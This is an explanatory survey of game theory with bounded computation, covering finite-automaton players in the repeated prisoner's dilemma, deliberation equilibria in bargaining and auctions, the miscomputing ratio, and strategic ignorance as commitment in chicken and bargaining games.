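Suppose using memory lowers Bob's payoff but not Alice's. In the equilibrium that Halpern and Pass describe, Bob plays tit for tat, while Alice cooperates for 19 rounds and defects in the last. Alice's total is about 23.96, which is 0.24 more than she would get if both cooperated for all 20 rounds. Bob gets −5 in the last round instead of 3, which lowers his total by 0.97, to about 22.74.

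Bob's charge has to be higher than before. He knows that Alice will defect in round 20 whatever he does, so if he could count, he would defect in rounds 19 and 20. He would gain 2 × 0.9^19 + 2 × 0.9^20, or about 0.51. A charge of 0.25 would not stop him, and Alice would then want to defect earlier too.

If the charge is above 0.51, Bob loses a little because Alice can count and counting isn't worth the charge to him. But he would lose far more if the charge on his memory were removed, since both players would then defect throughout and his total would fall from 22.74 to −23.7.

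### Capping the number of states

Earlier researchers obtained similar results with finite automata. An automaton has a set of states, an action for each state, and a rule that determines the next state based on the current state and the other player's move. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. An automaton that cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for 19 rounds and defects in the 20th needs 20 states, because the other player's moves don't reveal the round number.

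In a 20-round game, capping both players at 19 states makes tit for tat an equilibrium, even if states are free and payoffs are not discounted. Neyman's 1985 theorem covers much larger caps. As Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, for any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, the players can come within 1/k of the cooperative payoff in equilibrium. With k = 3, the caps in a 1,000-round game could be anywhere from 10 states to a billion, if 1,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply.

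A player with a billion states could easily count to 1,000. But in these equilibria, players make random moves for a short time and then have to remember them, which uses up the states they would need for counting. Halpern and Pass doubt that this explains why people cooperate, because the strategies are complicated and require large automata.

Neyman reports that Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result in 1994. Cooperation is possible as long as at least one player's cap grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. If both caps grow exponentially at a high enough rate, the original equilibria return. In a 20-round game, an automaton with 2^20 − 1 states, about a million, can carry out any plan because it can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the other player could have made so far. Two players with that many states will defect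 throughout. For 100 rounds, the equivalent number of states is about 10^30.

In long games with limits on memory, cooperation is only one of many possible equilibrium outcomes. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that the equilibrium payoffs of such games come to include every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone.

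### Charging for every state

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes that players prefer automata with fewer states instead of capping the number of states. The game repeats forever, and each player chooses an automaton to maximize their long-run average payoff, using the number of states only to break ties.

Tit for tat is not an equilibrium of this game. Two players who use it always cooperate, so neither ever enters the defecting state, and each would prefer an automaton that always cooperates because it has one fewer state. The other player could then defect without being punished. Halpern and Pass reach a different result partly because their programs receive the other player's last move without using memory to store it, whereas Rubinstein counts the state that records it.

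Rubinstein also lets players replace their automata during the game, and proves that they then can't sustain full cooperation. They can defect in every round or take turns, with one player defecting while the other cooperates. In Halpern and Pass's version of the dilemma, equal turns give each player an average payoff of 0. Taking turns works because both players regularly use their defecting states, so they need no extra states to threaten defection.

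Players can do better if they can't replace their automata during the game. Suppose each automaton starts by defecting, cooperates once the other has defected, and returns to the defecting state if the other defects again. Both players defect in round 1 and then cooperate forever. Neither can drop the defecting state, because both need it in round 1. But if they could change automata after that round, both would drop it, and the threat that sustains cooperation would disappear.

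In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) study players who choose their automata once. If extra states don't reduce a player's payoff, then by the folk theorem almost any feasible pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided both are above −3. For example, player 1 might defect in every other round while player 2 always cooperates, which gives them average payoffs of 4 and −1.

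If each state in an automaton lowers its player's payoff, this can't be an equilibrium. A best reply to an automaton never needs more states than that automaton has, because it only has to track that automaton's current state. The two automata in an equilibrium must therefore be the same size. But player 2 takes the same action in both kinds of round and can tell them apart by player 1's moves, so player 2 needs only one state for both and could use a smaller automaton than player 1.

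In general, whenever one player repeats an action, the other must repeat theirs too. The players can mix rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, or mix rounds in which only player 1 defects with rounds in which only player 2 does. No other mixture is possible, so in this game their payoffs must either be equal or add up to zero.

These restrictions depend on the details of the model. Hernandez and Solan find that if memory is costly and players can choose their automata at random, the folk theorem's wide range of payoffs returns as the cost approaches zero. In the simulations in *Finite Automata Play Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Information Processing Costs*, a population of automata that began by defecting often evolved to cooperate. Penalizing large automata made cooperation break down, but penalizing frequent switches between states did not.

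### The tyranny of the weak

A limited player can also gain at the expense of an unlimited one. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, call this "the tyranny of the weak". In their model, the game repeats forever and both players care about their long-run average payoffs. The weak player must use a finite automaton, while the strong player can use any strategy.

The weak player's automaton must also be connected, meaning that the strong player can move it from any state to any other by some sequence of moves. Tit for tat is connected because a player who has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating, but an automaton that defects forever after a single defection is not connected.

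Gilboa and Samet prove that the strong player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton. One such strategy uses a list of all connected automata. The strong player assumes that the weak player is using the first automaton on the list that fits the moves so far, and plays the best reply to it. The strong player also occasionally tries moves that would distinguish this automaton from others on the list. Each wrong prediction eliminates an automaton, so the strong player eventually settles on one that behaves exactly like the weak player's. If the experiments become rare enough, they don't affect the long-run average payoff.

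This works only because the strong player can undo the effects of any experiment. Suppose the weak player might be using either an automaton that always cooperates or one that cooperates until the strong player defects and then defects forever. The strong player can't tell them apart without defecting. Defecting forever is best against the first, raising the average payoff from 3 to 5, but a single defection against the second lowers it from 3 to −3, so no strategy is best against both.

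The weak player can predict that the strong player will find the best reply, and can choose an automaton to exploit this. In the prisoner's dilemma, an automaton with three states is enough:

- *Collect*: defect. If the other player cooperates, go to Reward. Otherwise stay.
- *Reward*: cooperate. If the other player cooperates, go to Collect. Otherwise go to Penalty.
- *Penalty*: defect. If the other player cooperates, go to Collect. Otherwise stay.

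The automaton starts in Collect and is connected. The strong player's main options have these long-run averages:

| Strong player's reply | Strong player's average | Weak player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1 | 4 |
| Defect in Reward, cooperate otherwise | −1.67 | 1.67 |
| Always defect | −3 | −3 |

The strong player therefore cooperates in every round, although the weak player defects in half of them. If the weak player had used tit for tat, the strong player would also have cooperated, and both would have averaged 3. A harsher automaton that cooperates in only one round in three would give the weak player 4.33 and the strong player −2.33. If it cooperated in only one round in four, the strong player would do no better by complying than by always defecting.

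The weak player profits like a firm that sets its output before its rival does, by fixing a plan that the other player then adapts to. Two unlimited players could also average 4 and −1 in equilibrium, but they could equally well reverse these payoffs or get 3 each. When only the weak player has to use an automaton, and the strong player will reliably find the best reply to it, the weak player can choose among these outcomes. The strong player would like to threaten to defect unless the terms are equal, but carrying out this threat would lower its own average from −1 to −3.

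Once the weak player has chosen an automaton, the strong player still benefits from learning it, which raises the strong player's average payoff from −3 to −1. The harm comes from how the weak player responds to knowing that the strong player can learn.

Gilboa and Samet show that the weak player has no such advantage in a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The strong player can use the list of automata to predict the weak player's moves with only finitely many mistakes, and so eventually wins every round. This works even if the automaton isn't connected, because the strong player only has to predict its next move and doesn't need to experiment.

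### Long play and learning

Gilboa and Samet's theorem assumes endless play, which gives the strong player unlimited time to learn the weak player's automaton. The blackmail can work in a short game if the strong player already knows the automaton.

If the weak player shows the three-state automaton to the strong player before a 20-round game without discounting, the strong player's best reply is to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last. The automaton is then in Reward and can no longer retaliate. The strong player averages −0.9 and the weak player 3.6. If the game never ends but payoffs are discounted, a strong player who knows the automaton cooperates in every round if δ is above about 0.64.

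If the strong player has to learn the automaton from its moves, a short game may end before it can do so. Suppose the automaton defects until the strong player has made a particular sequence of 20 moves, like the combination of a lock. There are about a million possible sequences, so the strong player is very unlikely to find the right one in 1,000 rounds. Both players would then mostly get −3, and the strong player would get even less in the rounds where it tried to cooperate. A weak player who wants to exploit the strong player's best reply should therefore use an automaton that is easy to learn, or reveal it in advance.

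In a zero-sum game, the player with less memory wants to be hard to predict. Neyman describes a way to outguess any automaton with n states and two actions, but the number of rounds it needs grows like n³ × 2^n. For ten states this is about a million, not counting a constant factor. He conjectured that an unlimited player needs far fewer rounds, on the order of n log n.

The strong player must also be vastly stronger to have a lasting advantage in these games. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) has both players use automata, with the size of one growing as a fixed power of the size of the other. As both automata get larger, the value of the game approaches its value for a single round, so the larger automaton's advantage disappears. The weaker player can choose a long sequence of moves at random, and the stronger player doesn't have enough states to learn it. Neyman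 shows that an exponentially larger automaton can overcome this randomization. If the weaker automaton has 100 states, one of cubic size has a million (100³) and one of exponential size has about 10^30 (2^100), though the theorems concern very large automata and don't give exact thresholds.

Blackmail requires much less strength, since the strong player can comply by using a one-state automaton that always cooperates. But the weak player has to expect the strong player to find this reply. If the weak player knew that the strong player would play tit for tat regardless, the weak player's best reply would be to cooperate, and the strong player would average 3 instead of −1.

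## Choosing what to compute in bargaining and auctions

An agent that negotiates or bids often has several problems it could think about, including its rival's. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) analyses bargaining between agents who must choose which of these problems to work on, and treats that choice as part of each agent's strategy. Larson and Sandholm later called an equilibrium in such strategies a deliberation equilibrium.

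### Two delivery companies

In their main example, two delivery companies each have their own parcels and vans. They can plan their routes separately, or pool their parcels and vans under a joint plan, which may save mileage. No known method is sure to find the best routes quickly for either company's own problem or for the joint problem. The companies have T steps of computing time before a deadline, and a company can spend each step on its own problem, the other company's problem or the joint problem. Neither can see what the other is computing.

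At the deadline, one company (the proposer) makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to pay the other (the receiver) an amount x if they pool. If the receiver accepts, both companies follow the proposer's joint plan, and the proposer keeps the rest of the plan's value. If the receiver refuses, each company follows its own plan, and the value of that plan is the company's fallback.

Both companies use anytime algorithms, which always have a solution ready and improve it as they run. Each company predicts the improvement using a "performance-profile tree" for each problem, based on records of earlier runs. Each node of the tree is a solution value that the algorithm can reach after a given number of steps, and each branch has a probability. The prediction depends on the path as well as the current value. Suppose two runs both have a plan worth 8 after two steps, but the first rose from 4 while the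 second was already at 8 after one step. If earlier runs like the first usually went on to reach 12, and those like the second stayed at 8, only the first is worth continuing.

If the receiver accepts an offer of x with probability P(x), the proposer's expected payoff is:

P(x) × (value of its joint plan − x) + [1 − P(x)] × (value of its own plan)

Steps are free but limited, so a company that uses one on the joint problem ends up with a worse fallback than it could have had. A proposer that uses a step on the receiver's problem improves neither of its plans, but it learns more about P(x), because the receiver will refuse any offer below its own fallback.

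### When the companies know who will make the offer

The receiver's dominant strategy is to spend every step on its own problem and accept any offer at least as good as its fallback. The receiver would gain nothing by working on the joint problem, since the companies can only use the proposer's joint plan.

The proposer's best strategy depends on the trees. Suppose first that they are deterministic, so that both companies know in advance what each step will achieve. There are three steps, the receiver's own plan will be worth 8, and the proposer's plans are worth nothing until it works on them:

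| Steps spent on the problem | Value of the proposer's own plan | Value of its joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 17 |

If the proposer spends all three steps on the joint problem, it can offer 8 and keep 9. If it spends them all on its own problem, it gets 7. Any split gives it only 6, because it can use just one of its two plans, so steps spent on the other are wasted. Larson and Sandholm prove that with deterministic trees and a known deadline, the proposer never needs to split its steps. It works only on the joint problem if the final joint value minus the receiver's fallback is more than the proposer's own best fallback, and only on its own problem if it is less. In this example, the receiver spends all its time on a plan that nobody uses, but the proposer has to offer it 8 because it has that plan to fall back on.

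With stochastic trees, the results are uncertain, and the proposer may want to study the receiver's problem. Suppose two steps on the joint problem give a plan worth 15, and three give one worth 16. The proposer's own plan is worth 2 however long the proposer works on it. The receiver's plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10, and one step shows which.

If the proposer spends all three steps on the joint problem, it can offer 10 and keep 6 for certain. It does better by offering 4, which the receiver accepts half the time, for an average of ½ × 12 + ½ × 2 = 7. If it instead spends the first step on the receiver's problem, it can offer exactly the receiver's fallback and keep either 11 or 5, an average of 8. The receiver averages 7 under either of the last two strategies. The proposer gains because the receiver no longer refuses its offers.

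If the receiver's algorithm uses random numbers, the proposer can't be sure of reproducing the same run. In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, Larson and Sandholm let an agent emulate such an algorithm by choosing the random numbers itself, then going back and trying others. The agent learns what its rival might have found but can't use the results as plans of its own.

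A proposer facing stochastic trees may switch problems several times as results come in. Larson and Sandholm find its best strategy by working backwards from the deadline, but this can take an enormous amount of computation. If every node in the three trees has two branches and there are ten steps, their upper bound on the running time is about 8^100, or 2 × 10^90. The equilibrium therefore assumes, like the rules for single agents, that someone has worked out the strategy in advance. If the deadline is uncertain, the proposer must also allow for having to make its offer early. Finding the best strategy is much easier with deterministic trees, where the proposer never needs to study the receiver's problem and the running time grows only like T².

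### When either company may make the offer

If the companies don't know who will make the offer, each needs both a good joint plan and a good fallback. Larson and Sandholm show that some of these games have no equilibrium unless the companies randomise.

For example, suppose each company has two steps, and a coin toss at the deadline decides who proposes. One step on a company's own problem gives it a fallback worth 4, and a second adds nothing. One step on the joint problem gives a plan worth 10, and two give a plan worth 12. Each company can either work only on the joint problem or spend one step on each.

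A company does better by doing the opposite of what its rival expects. If the rival expects the company to have a fallback, it will offer 4. The company would get this offer even without a fallback, so it should secretly spend both steps on the joint problem, which earns it 2 more whenever it proposes. If the rival expects the company to have no fallback, it will offer nothing. The company should then split its steps, because it gains 4 when it receives the offer and loses only 2 when it makes one.

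In the symmetric equilibrium, each company works only on the joint problem a third of the time, and each expects a payoff of 5. If neither could work on its own problem, each would get 12 or nothing with equal chance, for an average of 6. The option of building a fallback therefore lowers each company's expected payoff by 1. With unlimited steps, both could have a fallback and the best joint plan, and each would again expect 6. The loss thus comes from the limit on computing combined with each company's response to the other.

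In a richer model, the companies take turns making offers while they compute. Early offers could reveal what a company has computed, but Larson and Sandholm find that in equilibrium the companies make no offers until the first company's deadline. The result is equivalent to bargaining with a single final offer.

### Why a second-price auction loses its dominant strategy

In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For a bidder who knows what the item is worth, bidding that amount is a dominant strategy. The bid affects only whether the bidder wins, and a bidder who bids the true value wins exactly when the price is below that value.

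Suppose that an item is worth either 0 or 10 to a bidder, with equal probability, and that computing the value costs 1. The bidder should bid the average, 5, if it doesn't compute the value, and 0 or 10, depending on the result, if it does. Against a rival bid of b, its expected payoff from computing is ½(10 − b) − 1.

| Rival's bid | Payoff from bidding 5 without computing | Payoff from computing first | Net value of computing |
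|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Against a rival bid of 1, the bidder should bid 5 without computing, because the price is low enough to justify the risk. Against 5, it should compute. Against 9.5, it should neither compute nor try to win, since even a valuable item would bring a profit of only 0.5. Computing is best when the rival's bid is between 2 and 8.

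No strategy is best against all three bids, so the bidder has no dominant strategy. Larson and Sandholm, in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, credit this observation to Sandholm (2000), who discusses the auction's limitations in *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions*. Bidding truthfully is still best once a bidder has finished computing, but whether to compute depends on the rival.

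The gross value of computing is positive in every row of the table, so computing harms the bidder only through its cost. If computing were free, the bidder would do best to compute and then bid truthfully against any rival.

### Computing on a rival's valuation

A bidder that must pay to value an item can save money by first finding out whether it has a chance of winning. Suppose the rival's value is equally likely to be 5 or 12, and the rival can compute it for free. The bidder can learn the rival's value for 0.2. If it computes its own value immediately, it gains 1.5 when the rival's value is 5 and loses 1 when it is 12, for an average gain of 0.25. If it learns the rival's value first, it can compute its own only when the rival's is 5, for an average gain of ½ × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.55.

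Larson and Sandholm call computing on a rival's problem strong strategic computation. In weak strategic computation, a bidder uses what it already knows about a rival's performance profile without computing on the rival's problem. If the profiles are deterministic, only the weak kind occurs in a second-price auction, because a bidder would learn nothing from the strong kind.

Larson and Sandholm's more surprising result is about the English auction, in which the price rises openly until only one bidder is left. Bidders usually learn about each other for free by watching who drops out. But in our example, the rival stays in until the price reaches 5, whichever value it has. If the rival drops out then, the auction ends and our bidder pays 5 for an item that may be worthless. The information arrives too late to help our bidder decide whether to compute, so paying 0.2 beforehand is still worthwhile.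 Larson and Sandholm prove that this can't happen if at most one bidder has an uncertain profile.

They also compare bidders who pay for unlimited computing with bidders who compute for free until a deadline:

| Auction | Strategic computation if computing is free but limited? | Strategic computation if computing is unlimited but costly? |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, one item | No | Yes |
| English, one item | No | Yes |
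| First-price or Dutch, one item | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Vickrey, several items | Yes | Yes |

In the first two auctions, a bidder with free computing steps and one item to value can do no better than to use them on its own valuation. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a Dutch auction the price falls until someone buys. In both, a bidder wants to pay only slightly more than its rival would, so it can profit from knowing the rival's value even if it already knows its own.

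The generalized Vickrey auction extends the second-price auction to bundles of items. A bidder with a deadline may not have time to value every bundle, but can save steps by ignoring those a rival is sure to win. As in the delivery companies' problem, computation is free but has an opportunity cost. With deterministic profiles, bidders in this auction use only weak strategic computation.

### Can better rules prevent it?

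Computing on a rival's valuation takes resources that a bidder could have spent on its own. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, ask whether a designer could write rules that remove the incentive to do it. They look for a mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns agents' messages into an outcome and payments, with four properties:

- *Non-deliberative*: the mechanism does not work out the agents' valuations for them.
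- *Deliberation-proof*: in equilibrium, no agent computes on another's valuation.
- *Non-deceiving*: no agent gains by sending a message that would rule out its true value. An agent that values an item at 5 may say that it is worth at least 3, but not that it is worth at least 7.
- *Sensitive*: every agent can affect the outcome.

The theorem applies to agents who care only about their own value for the outcome, minus their payment and the cost of their computation, and to mechanisms that let them report only their valuations. No such mechanism has all four properties for every possible combination of algorithms and costs, though one may still work well for many groups of agents.

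The problem is trivial without the last property, since giving the item to someone at random satisfies the other three. If the first property were dropped, agents could give the mechanism their algorithms and costs, and it could do the computing and charge them for it. The revelation principle holds here only in this impractical form.

The proof starts with mechanisms in which agents report once. Bidder 1 can value the item very cheaply. Bidder 2 must pay K to learn its own value but only 1 to learn bidder 1's. With probability p, bidder 1's value is so high that bidder 2 can't win. Learning bidder 1's value first saves bidder 2 the cost K with probability p, so it is better than computing its own value immediately if pK is more than 1. For instance, if K is 3 and p is one half, learning bidder 1's value costs 1 and saves 1.5 on average.

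A mechanism with several stages could give bidder 2 this information without bidder 2 having to compute it. If its messages don't reveal whether bidder 1's value is high, bidder 2 will still want to find out for itself, but if they do, bidder 1 has a reason to lie. In the earlier example, suppose bidder 1's value is 5. If bidder 2 knows this, it will compute its own value and win half the time, so bidder 1 expects 2.5. If bidder 1 can convince bidder 2 that its value is 12, bidder 2 will give up without computing, and bidder 1 gets the item for nothing, a gain of 5.

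In *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, a later version of the argument, Larson and Sandholm consider which property to relax, and they would keep the ban on misleading messages. Their earlier experiments suggested that agents study each other mainly when some can compute much more easily than others, so a mechanism might be deliberation-proof as long as these differences are small. A designer could also pay the agents who compute easily to value items for everyone. Or the mechanism could collect a little information about how easily each agent can compute and advise each of them when to do so.

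Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2007) study sealed-bid auctions in which bidders can investigate only their own values, which rules out strong strategic computation. They later showed that when bidders' values are independent, the only auction that gives such bidders a dominant strategy is one with sequential posted prices, in which the seller offers the item to one bidder at a fixed price and, if that bidder refuses, offers it to the next. A bidder offered a price of 5 has the same choice as one facing a rival bid of 5 in the second-price auction, but knows the price before deciding whether to compute.

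Larson and Sandholm's theorem also seems too broad as stated. They count posted prices among the mechanisms it covers, yet a bidder who faces a fixed price and can wait for its turn has no reason to study its rivals or mislead them. The proof relies on a case in which bidder 1, with a low value, wins if bidder 2's value is also low and loses if it is high. With posted prices, the value of a bidder later in line can't affect whether an earlier one gets the item. The argument is stronger for auctions in which bidders compete directly. However, a seller who posts prices may sell to a bidder who values the item at 6 when a later one would have valued it at 10, or may not sell it at all.

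### The miscomputing ratio

Larson and Sandholm (2002), in *Miscomputing Ratio*, measure how much bidders lose by choosing for themselves what to compute. They imagine a controller who tells each bidder what to compute but lets it bid as it likes. The ratio is:

miscomputing ratio = (highest total payoff the controller can achieve) / (total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium)

A ratio of 1 means that the bidders lose nothing by choosing for themselves.

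Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction can compute for free until a deadline, by which time the item will be worth 10 to the first and 9 to the second. Each computes and bids its value. The first wins, pays 9 and gains 1, and the second gets nothing. The controller would forbid the second bidder from computing. The second would then bid 0 and the first would gain 10, so the ratio is 10. If the second value were 9.99, the ratio would be 1,000, and it grows without limit as the two values get closer. If the top two values always differ by at least some minimum, the ratio is at most the highest possible value divided by that minimum.

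These numbers overstate the harm, because the seller gains what the bidders lose. Larson and Sandholm's 2003 version of *Miscomputing Ratio* includes the auctioneer's payoff. Counted that way, the total in this example is 10 with or without the controller, so the ratio is 1. The controller helps the bidders just as an agreement not to bid against each other would.

A small fee for computing can achieve the same result for the bidders. Suppose each must pay 0.5 to compute. The first bidder's payoff comes first:

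| | Second bidder computes | Second bidder doesn't compute |
|---|---|---|
| **First bidder computes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 9.5, 0 |
| **First bidder doesn't compute** | 0, 8.5 | 0, 0 |

The first bidder does better by computing, regardless of what the second does, so the second stays out. This is the only equilibrium, and the controller would choose the same computations, so the ratio is 1. The first bidder's payoff rises from 1 to 9.5 because computation is no longer free, while the seller's revenue falls from 9 to 0.

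The fee must be less than the difference between the two values. If it were 2, the first bidder would lose 1 by computing when the second also computes. In one equilibrium, only the second bidder would then compute, and in another, both would randomise and have an expected payoff of zero. The ratio would again be infinite. Larson and Sandholm suggest that a designer could set a small fee without knowing the bidders' performance profiles, but when the values are very close, only a tiny fee is sure to work.

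When computing has a real cost, only part of the bidders' loss goes to the seller. In another of their examples, the item is worth the same to both bidders once they have computed, and each knows only its own cost of computing. Suppose the item is worth 10 and each cost is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10. A bidder profits only if the other doesn't compute, since otherwise the price is 10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each computes if its cost is below 5. A quarter of the time both pay to compute and neither makes a profit, and a quarter of the time neither computes and nobody uses the item. The combined gain of the bidders and the seller, after computing costs, averages 5. A controller who always chose the bidder with the lower cost would raise this to about 6.67, so the ratio is about 1.33 even when it includes the seller.

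## Limiting one's own reasoning as a commitment in chicken and bargaining

The weak player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma benefited from a limit it couldn't avoid. A player without that limit can sometimes gain a similar advantage by giving up the ability to respond to a rival, or by refusing to find out what the rival is doing.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the underlying idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly losing the ability to make concessions. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 20 for something the seller would sell for as little as 10. If the buyer sends an agent with orders to pay 12 and no way to ask for new ones, the seller must take 12 or lose the sale.

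Schelling later applied this to knowledge. According to *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011), he held that ignorance can help a player "if it is recognized and taken into account by an opponent". The paper gives the example of two people about to collide on a crowded street. If one is distracted, the other has to step aside, so someone who foresees this can stare at the ground on purpose.

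### Looking and not looking in chicken

The two pedestrians are in effect playing chicken. With the payoffs used so far, Ann averages 2 in the mixed equilibrium but gets only 1 if Bob knows that she can foresee his move. Her foresight therefore has a value of −1, even though it is free.

Now suppose each driver can choose whether to look at the other's move, and both see these choices before they steer. If only one looks, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither looks and they play the mixed equilibrium, each averages 2. If both look, the outcome is less clear, because each would need the other's decision before making their own. Their average payoff in that case, x, can't be more than 3 each, because no outcome gives the two drivers more than 6 in total.

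| | Bob looks | Bob doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann looks** | x, x | 1, 4 |
| **Ann doesn't look** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ann does better by not looking, whatever Bob does (4 rather than at most 3, or 2 rather than 1), and the same is true for Bob. Refusing to look is therefore safe, and both drivers get what they would get if neither could look.

The result changes if a driver who refuses to look always goes straight. Two refusals then cause a crash:

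| | Bob looks | Bob doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann looks** | x, x | 1, 4 |
| **Ann doesn't look** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of chicken, with looking in place of swerving, and each driver wants to be the only one who refuses to look. Suppose that two drivers who both look get confused and fall back on the mixed equilibrium, so that x is 2. If they also randomise over whether to look, each refuses two thirds of the time, so both refuse 4/9 of the time. Each then averages 1.33, which is less than the 2 they would get if neither could look.

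The two versions differ in what a driver can still learn after refusing to look at the other's move. In the first, Ann finds out whether Bob has also refused. If he has, she can stop assuming that he will give way. In the second, she has to choose a move without knowing whether he has refused. If she expects him to look, her best move is to go straight, and he may be reasoning the same way about her. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the result as both drivers throwing out their steering wheels at the same time.

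Even the first version depends on neither driver being able to act early. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, study games in which each player can move in either of two periods, and a player who waits can respond to the other's early move. They find that most mixed equilibria don't survive when players can choose when to move. In chicken, if both drivers plan to wait and then randomise, Ann can go straight early and get 4 instead of averaging 2. If both plan to randomise early, she can wait, see what Bob does and average 2.5.

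### Dividing ten units

Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 units to divide. Bob demands a whole number of units, and then Ann does. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

If Bob knows that Ann will see his demand, he can ask for 9. She can then have 1 by asking for 1, or nothing by asking for more. (He could even ask for 10, since she would get nothing whatever she did, but she would then have no reason to let him have it.)

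If Bob knows that Ann won't see his demand, he can't rely on her to adjust to it. Any two demands that add up to 10 now form an equilibrium. Bob could still ask for 9 and Ann for 1, if each expected it of the other. To predict a better result for Ann, we have to assume which equilibrium the players will choose.

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) assume that players who can't see each other's demands will each ask for half. They argue that this equilibrium stands out because it is the only one with equal payoffs, apart from an implausible one in which both players demand everything and get nothing. Schelling called such a solution focal. Under Poulsen and Roos's assumption, Ann gets 5 by not looking and 1 by looking, so the gross value of looking is −4.

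Refusing to look is also harmless under a weaker assumption, that the players settle on some equilibrium that gives Ann at least 1. The larger danger is that they don't settle on an equilibrium. If Ann asks for 5 without looking and Bob asks for 6, both get nothing, but if she had looked, she would have taken 4. Asking for 5 without looking is better than a certain 1 only if the probability that Bob asks for 5 or less is greater than one fifth.

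Ann could also try to gain more than half by refusing to look and fixing her demand at 9. If Bob knows this, his best reply is to ask for 1. But if he has fixed his own demand at 9 without knowing about hers, both get nothing, as in the second version of the looking game.

A refusal to look therefore works as a commitment only if the rival can observe it while he can still respond. Ann must refuse before Bob makes his demand, because once he has asked for 9, refusing to look can't change his mind and only loses her the chance to take the remaining unit. Her refusal must also be irreversible. If Bob expects her to peek at the last moment, he will ask for 9 anyway.

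### When the rival might misread the commitment

A commitment may help only if the rival observes it without error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this argument with a game based on two competing firms. The leader chooses whether to expand, and the follower then chooses whether to give way. The leader's payoff comes first, in German marks:

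| | Follower gives way | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader doesn't expand** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader does better by not expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore holds firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the choice is visible, the leader can expand and get 4.80, because the follower will then give way.

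Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain the leader will expand, a report that the leader hasn't expanded must be a mistake, so the follower ignores it and gives way. But then the leader could get 6.40 by not expanding. The only equilibrium without randomising is for the leader not to expand and the follower to ignore the report, as if there were no report.

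Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. In one equilibrium of this game, the leader expands 99% of the time. A report that the leader hasn't expanded is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower no longer ignores it. The follower always gives way after a report that the leader has expanded, and about half the time after a report that it hasn't. The leader averages about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. If 10% of reports are wrong, the leader still averages 4.60 in the corresponding equilibrium.

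Other theorists have reached different conclusions. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, in all but exceptional games, at least one of the outcomes that rational players could reach with perfect observation survives almost unchanged when observation is subject to small errors. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies a contest in which the second player chooses how accurate a signal to pay for, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. But Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, examine many ways in which players might learn or evolve in Bagwell's example, and find that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the first mover's advantage disappears.

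In Huck and Müller's experiment, leaders mostly kept their advantage. When 1% of reports were wrong, 13 of 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with the same error rate, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers trusted the reports, holding firm in only 16 of 212 cases after a report that the leader had expanded. The students had studied some game theory, but those facing frequent errors needed several rounds to discover that expanding worked.

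Errors can also weaken Ann's position in the demand game. If Bob is certain that she won't look, he dismisses any report that she is looking and asks for 5 anyway. Looking then has no downside for her, and it protects her if he asks for 6 by mistake, so she has a reason to look.

The mixed equilibrium of chicken is less fragile, because when Ann refuses to look, Bob does equally well whether he swerves or goes straight. He can therefore respond to a report that she is looking even if he thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose 10% of reports are wrong. Bob goes straight if he hears that Ann is looking, and otherwise swerves with probability 5/9. Ann then gets 2 by refusing to look and about 1.17 by looking, so she refuses.

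### Commitments that fail or collide

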